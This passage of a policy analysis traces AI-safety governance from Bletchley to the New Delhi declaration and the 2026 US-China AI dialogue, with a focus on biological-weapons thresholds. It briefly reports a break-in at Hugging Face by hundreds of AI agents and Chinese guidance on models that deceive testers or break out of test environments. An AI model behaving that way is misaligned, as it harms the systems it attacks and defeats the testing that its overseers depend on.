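In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie Endowment collection about the summit, Singh writes that the series had by then shifted "decisively" towards spreading AI and using it for development. She describes Bletchley as having focused on the existential risks of advanced AI. This common summary omits the roundtable on misuse, which came first on the British programme. People who remember Bletchley only for existential risk can approve of the change of direction without noticing that it also took weapons off the agenda.

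### Why Britain and America could sign this one

The official list of endorsements has 87 countries, the European Union and the UN's agricultural development fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), a page on an Indian government information portal, gives 91 countries and organisations, probably because a few joined late. The United States, Britain and China are on the official list. So are Israel, Saudi Arabia and the Philippines, which had signed at Bletchley but not in Paris.

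These signatures help explain the refusals a year earlier. In Paris, American officials had reportedly objected to mentions of existential risk, environmental impact and the United Nations, and to the words "inclusive and sustainable". The New Delhi declaration contains neither word and doesn't mention existential risk or the UN. Its only environmental point is that AI places growing demands on energy and natural resources. This doesn't prove that Washington asked for the changes. But the United States signed a text with almost nothing about security, which counts against the idea that it refused in Paris for lack of security content. China's signature can't have been a decisive obstacle either, since the Americans signed in New Delhi alongside China, Russia and Iran.

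Britain's spokesman had complained that the Paris statement did not sufficiently address hard questions of national security. The New Delhi text addresses none of them, but Britain endorsed it anyway. British ministers may have come to expect less of the summits and decided to rely on their own institute. But the most obvious difference is that the United States signed the New Delhi text, which makes it more likely that Britain's refusal to sign in Paris depended on the American refusal.

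### What the companies promised in India

Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* reports that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta signed new voluntary commitments in New Delhi, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket. The five American companies had also signed the Seoul commitments, so the two sets are easy to compare.

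*India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, from the Indian news agency IANS, reports that the companies would share anonymised, aggregated information about how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They would also strengthen their tests of how well models work in different languages and cultural settings.

Aggregated usage figures and tests in more languages are reasonable to ask for, but neither has much to do with weapons. Usage figures can show which professions use chatbots, but they would be a poor way to find one person asking about a toxin. Tests in more languages could matter for safety if a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Bengali. However, the companies aimed to make models perform better in those languages.

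IAPS called the promises a retreat from Seoul, where companies had agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and hold back models that exceeded them. The new promises didn't cancel the Seoul commitments, which several companies had still not kept a year after the deadline. Governments could have pressed those companies in New Delhi, where most of the industry's leaders were present, including the heads of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But the declaration that governments could sign there recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

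IAPS also noted that the official texts differed sharply from what the executives were saying. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that early forms of superintelligence could be a couple of years away, and called for an international AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency is a useful comparison for weapons risk because it inspects nuclear materials and facilities to check that they comply with agreed rules. An AI equivalent would need agreed rules on what a model may do, and governments had not written any.

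### Biosecurity at the edge of the programme

Butchello, who works on biological policy at NTI, wrote before the summit that the combination of AI and biology "still isn't getting the attention it needs", though he acknowledged that safety remained part of the dialogue as one of the seven themes. He wanted governments and research funders to give developers incentives to build safeguards into biological design tools, and each country to regulate the most dangerous capabilities itself. These proposals were more modest than the goals of NTI's meeting in Paris, where specialists had hoped to work towards common thresholds.

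One of the projects he described would attach information to AI-generated biological designs to help companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders for them. Part of the project's appeal is that it doesn't require eighty governments to agree. The project also suggests that NTI had adapted to what summit participants would now accept, though NTI may simply have found a practical problem it could solve sooner.

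The New Delhi summit's official programme included a two-hour panel on AI safety and biosecurity on the morning of 18 February, according to a registration form, Atlantic Council and INHR's *AI Safety and Biosecurity in Asia* (2026). The speakers included a policy adviser from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a retired Indian general and a former American assistant secretary of defence who advised the company Cognition AI. The form lists no serving ministers and nobody from the companies that had made the Seoul commitments. The venue was the hotel Le Méridien, while the UN held its side events at Bharat Mandapam, the main summit complex. According to UN ODET's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), the UN events were about scientific evidence, children's safety and global development.

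An official panel on biosecurity is slightly more than the Paris organisers offered, since the biology meeting there was only a side event. But the panel had no more connection to the declaration, whose text officials had circulated eight days earlier.

### The United Nations and the weapons treaty

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Paris signatories had supported. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue lets governments discuss policy, so neither can order a company to change a model. The panel could still help with biological misuse. Bengio's report already reviews the evidence, but a government that did not help commission it may find a UN assessment easier to accept.

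Politics will probably limit both. China wants the UN to have a central role in AI governance, and the United States rejects global governance of AI altogether. IAPS doubted that UN bodies could keep up with the technology and thought it unclear how the dialogue would work. A discussion open to every government is also poorly suited to comparing secret test results on pathogens.

The Biological Weapons Convention legally bans the weapons themselves, which the AI forums do not. Each member state must also stop anyone on its territory from making them, so the treaty covers a private person who uses a chatbot to make such a weapon, but only through that person's government. The convention's great weakness is that, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, it has no inspectors and no agreed method of checking compliance.

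President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention and develop an AI system to verify compliance. The system would be used to catch governments that cheat. Ministers in Seoul had worried that AI could help non-state actors, and a system for verifying states' compliance would not measure how much help a chatbot gives a novice.

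The proposed AI system would also be hard to build. A fermenter that produces vaccines can also produce a pathogen, so software that finds suspicious purchases or publications can't establish what a laboratory intends. Governments would have to agree on what data to hand over and whose AI system to trust with it. The proposal does raise biological weapons and AI together before the world's governments, which the summit declarations had stopped doing, but it does not advance the Seoul task.

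### The network of safety institutes

Countries with AI safety institutes had built a more technical forum, an international network of the institutes that the United States announced in autumn 2024. Kraus recalls that it also included Australia, France and the European Union. Experts at the Paris biology meeting had hoped to use an expanded version of the network for further work on biological risk.

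By August 2025 several institutes were collaborating on tests for AI threats, and the British and Canadian institutes had signed an agreement to cooperate. Kraus presents these as exceptions to the general retreat from safety, though he does not say whether the tests covered biology. The clearest precedent for joint work, the British and American assessments of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in late 2024, involved only two countries.

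Two close allies can share secret biological results more easily than a dozen countries can. In a network of countries with different intelligence relationships, common tests on languages, fraud or cyberattacks will be easier to run than tests on biology. The members with the best evidence on biological uplift may therefore not share it with the network, though this is an inference from AISI's secrecy rules.

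The network's members also have no authority to set limits for governments. They could agree on a testing method, such as which novices to recruit and which internet tools to give the comparison group, and this would remove one reason companies' thresholds differ. Someone with political authority would still have to decide how large an effect is unacceptable.

### Washington and Beijing start talking

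Specialists had been discussing these risks with Chinese counterparts for years. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander recall that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing had run unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019. In 2026 the talks produced a Brookings report on AI risks from non-state actors. Brookings' *From Geneva*, a podcast recorded that summer with a participant in such talks, lists biological and cyber risks among the two sides' shared concerns.

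In May 2026, the week before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, MacCarthy and Schonander urged the United States and China to make sure that AI models do not help "bad actors" acquire biological or chemical weapons. They had a practical reason to include China, since a recent evaluation had found that Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did, a problem that no American law or company policy can fix.

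China and the United States agreed at the Beijing meeting to hold a formal dialogue on AI. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* reports that both were worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. Ministers had expressed a similar concern in Seoul, in a statement that China did not sign.

As the talks approached, Washington's agenda was mainly about computers. American officials wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and the alleged copying of American models by Chinese companies, according to *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Korea Times. They also suggested that AI laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-directed attacks. Officials could discuss the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by nearly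 700 agents built on OpenAI models, but nobody had a comparable example for biology.

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September to create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said in a fact sheet that the dialogue would cover "risks and benefits" and promised a meeting by November. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. His account of the fact sheet does not mention weapons or Trump's plan to verify compliance with the biological weapons treaty.

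Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, suggesting that future discussions could cover how to respond to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. This was the closest a senior official had come in the new talks to the concern expressed in Seoul. But Bessent was describing a possible agenda, and he did not include chemical weapons.

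China's recent guidance also addresses loss of control over AI. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that guidance from a Chinese standards committee now covers models that improve themselves, deceive their testers or break out of test environments. French organisers had dismissed loss of control as science fiction eighteen months earlier. By autumn 2026, it came up more often in official discussions than the risk of AI helping someone make a nerve agent.

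NTI tried to make biology more prominent. On the day of the September summit, it published *Trump-Xi Summit*, which urged the two presidents to start filling a "leadership vacuum" on AI and bioweapons. NTI's complaint fits the record of the summits fairly well, though an organisation with a mission to reduce biological threats would naturally make it.

### What happened in November

Bessent announced in November that the US-China AI dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He said before leaving for China that the two sides would advance it in Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice for testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up a direct channel for serious incidents.

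Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their main result on AI was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions made with it. Bessent described the understanding on American television the next day, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it doesn't appear in any written statement from the meeting. Like the military declaration in Paris, it restrains armed forces and does not cover misuse by civilians.

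Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that Trump also announced "joint guardrails" and said that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He gave no details showing whether the guardrails include biology. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi spoke of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. It is unclear whether officials also held a formal session of the dialogue that month.

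Mutual suspicion may be a bigger obstacle than the agenda. Bessent told the same interviewer that Chinese models were dangerous and behind any AI-based attack, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. A government that thinks this way has reason to ask Chinese developers to accept limits, but much less reason to accept the same limits itself.

### Which forum could take up the thresholds

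The forums differ most in who belongs to them and what they can make anyone do.

| Forum | Who takes part | What it could contribute | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Seven rich democracies and the EU | A code that already asks for biological tests | None, because the code is voluntary |
| AI summits | 87 countries endorsed the latest declaration | Ministers and company heads in one place | None |
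| UN panel and dialogue | Independent scientists, and all UN members | An assessment that more governments would accept | None |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Most of the world's governments | A legal ban on the weapons | Binds governments, but has no inspectors |
| Network of safety institutes | Government testing bodies | Common methods for measuring uplift | None |
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | Authority over most of the leading developers | None so far, though each can regulate its own companies |

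None of them is known to have taken over the work on shared thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul. The G7 and the New Delhi signatories did not mention it, and a treaty that bans biological weapons outright does not need to limit how much a chatbot may help someone make them. The institutes know enough to draft a threshold but have no mandate to adopt one.

The Paris summit also failed to produce a proper review of the companies' safety frameworks. The closest substitute is the OECD's reporting scheme for the Hiroshima code, under which companies explain in a common format how they manage risk. But the scheme covers different commitments, and companies report on their own practices without a government reviewing them.

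The American and Chinese governments are in the best position to agree on thresholds, because only two parties would have to sign and their companies build nearly all the most capable models. Two of the dialogue's aims could help. If officials agree on good practice for testing models, they will have a common way to measure biological uplift. To make the incident channel work, they will also have to decide which events are serious enough to report. A rule that each side must warn the other when a model gives novices significant help with a pathogen would in effect be a shared threshold, although it would require a warning and not a halt.

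Such a rule would be least effective against open models, which Chinese companies have released in large numbers and cannot recall. The two sides would also have to tell each other enough about dangerous answers to agree on what counts as significant help, but governments have been most determined to keep those results secret. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in the series that began at Bletchley.
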